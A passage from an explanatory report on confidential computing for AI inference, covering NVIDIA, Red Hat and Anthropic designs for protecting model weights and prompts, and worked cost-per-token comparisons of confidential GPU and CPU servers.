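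For customers' own servers, NVIDIA offers the key-release design described earlier. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* proposes encrypting the whole software package containing the model, so that the files are useless outside an approved TEE. Companies can build on these designs, but they aren't evidence that developers of leading models have shipped their weights this way. NVIDIA also warns that its design doesn't protect against bugs in the inference program. Encrypting the memory won't help if a customer can exploit such a bug to make the program output the model's weights.

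Anthropic proposed a different design, in which most of the inference software never sees the data or weights in plaintext. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) gives the steps:

1. A server that receives users' requests processes each prompt, encrypts it and passes it on.
2. The main inference software schedules the work but handles only encrypted data.
3. A small program called a loader, in a separate VM, decrypts the prompt and sends it to the AI chip.
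4. The loader encrypts the answer before returning it.

The weights stay encrypted until they reach the loader, which gets the key only after attestation. The loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build server has signed. As a result, an intruder who takes over the main inference software still can't read the weights.

This design doesn't yet keep out the machine owner. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips weren't well established. It was working on a system based on the design but described the research as early-stage. The blog post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%, but this is one person's forecast.

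### From lost throughput to cost per token

If a server costs the same per hour in both modes, a throughput loss of *x* raises the cost per token by *x* / (1 − *x*). If the confidential server also costs a share *p* more to rent, then:

confidential cost per token = normal cost × (1 + *p*) / (1 − *x*)

The last column below assumes a 10% higher rental price, purely as an illustration:

| Throughput loss | Where tests found a similar loss | Extra cost per token, same rental price | Extra cost per token, 10% higher rental price |
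|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, with patched software | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| 15% | Mistral-7B on an H100 | 17.6% | 29.4% |
| 35% | Qwen3-8B on a B200, with unpatched software | 53.8% | 69.2% |

With well-adapted software, even a modest difference in rental price therefore matters more than the throughput loss. Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* lists confidential GPUs at $11.92 an hour for a B300, $9.32 for a B200 and $2.78 for an RTX PRO 6000. The list covers only confidential machines, so it can't be used to calculate how much of the rent pays for protection.

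At $9.32 an hour in both modes, the B200 tests described earlier give these costs with 64 requests at once:

| Model | Normal mode, per million tokens | Confidential mode, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.23 | $0.38 |
| Nemotron-120B | $0.98 | $1.00 |

The small model costs 64% more in confidential mode, but that is only 15 cents more per million tokens. A hospital might not notice the difference, but a company that processes trillions of tokens would.

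The formula also assumes that the server is busy. If the hospital sends only a few requests an hour, it pays the same rent in either mode and has capacity to spare. The size of the smallest machine it can rent then matters much more. Verda offers the B200 only in groups of eight, and one group costs about $54,000 for 30 days of continuous use. A single RTX PRO 6000 costs about $2,000 for the same period. Similarly, Hopper's eight-GPU mode makes each token four times as expensive for a model that needs only two H100s, unless the hospital can use the other six.

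Privacy rules can add costs that hardware benchmarks don't include. Meta deletes the KV cache after each request, so the phone has to resend the whole conversation with every new question. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the GPU processes 27,500 prompt tokens over ten turns instead of 5,000, or 5.5 times as many. This adds prefill work but doesn't change the number of tokens the model generates.

### When a CPU is cheaper

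A confidential CPU can be cheaper than a GPU for small jobs. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, measured the speed of Llama 2 7B on their own Intel server with TDX and on a confidential H100 rented from Azure, using prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. They then calculated costs from Google Cloud's spot prices, the discounted rates for spare capacity.

For small batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU. The gap narrowed as batches grew and closed at a batch size of 128. Longer prompts also favored the GPU. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% cost advantage for the CPU into a 10% disadvantage.

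Confidential mode explains little of this difference. The H100 lost at most 7.5% of its throughput, so switching protection off would lower its cost only from 2 to about 1.85 times the CPU's. The difference comes mainly from the H100's high rental price and from small batches, which leave most of the GPU unused.

The CPU's advantage also depends on which machine the operator chooses. Beyond 32 cores, the CPU spent most of its time waiting for memory, so extra cores raised the rent but barely improved speed. An older Intel generation cost almost half as much and was up to 40% slower, so it could be even cheaper per token.

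For the hospital, a CPU could be enough if it runs a small model on short texts for a few users. Chrapek and colleagues also tested a system that searches documents for a language model, and it lost 6 to 7% of its performance when it ran entirely under TDX. But a CPU is a poor choice for large models. The 70B version of Llama 2 generated text more slowly than an average person reads.
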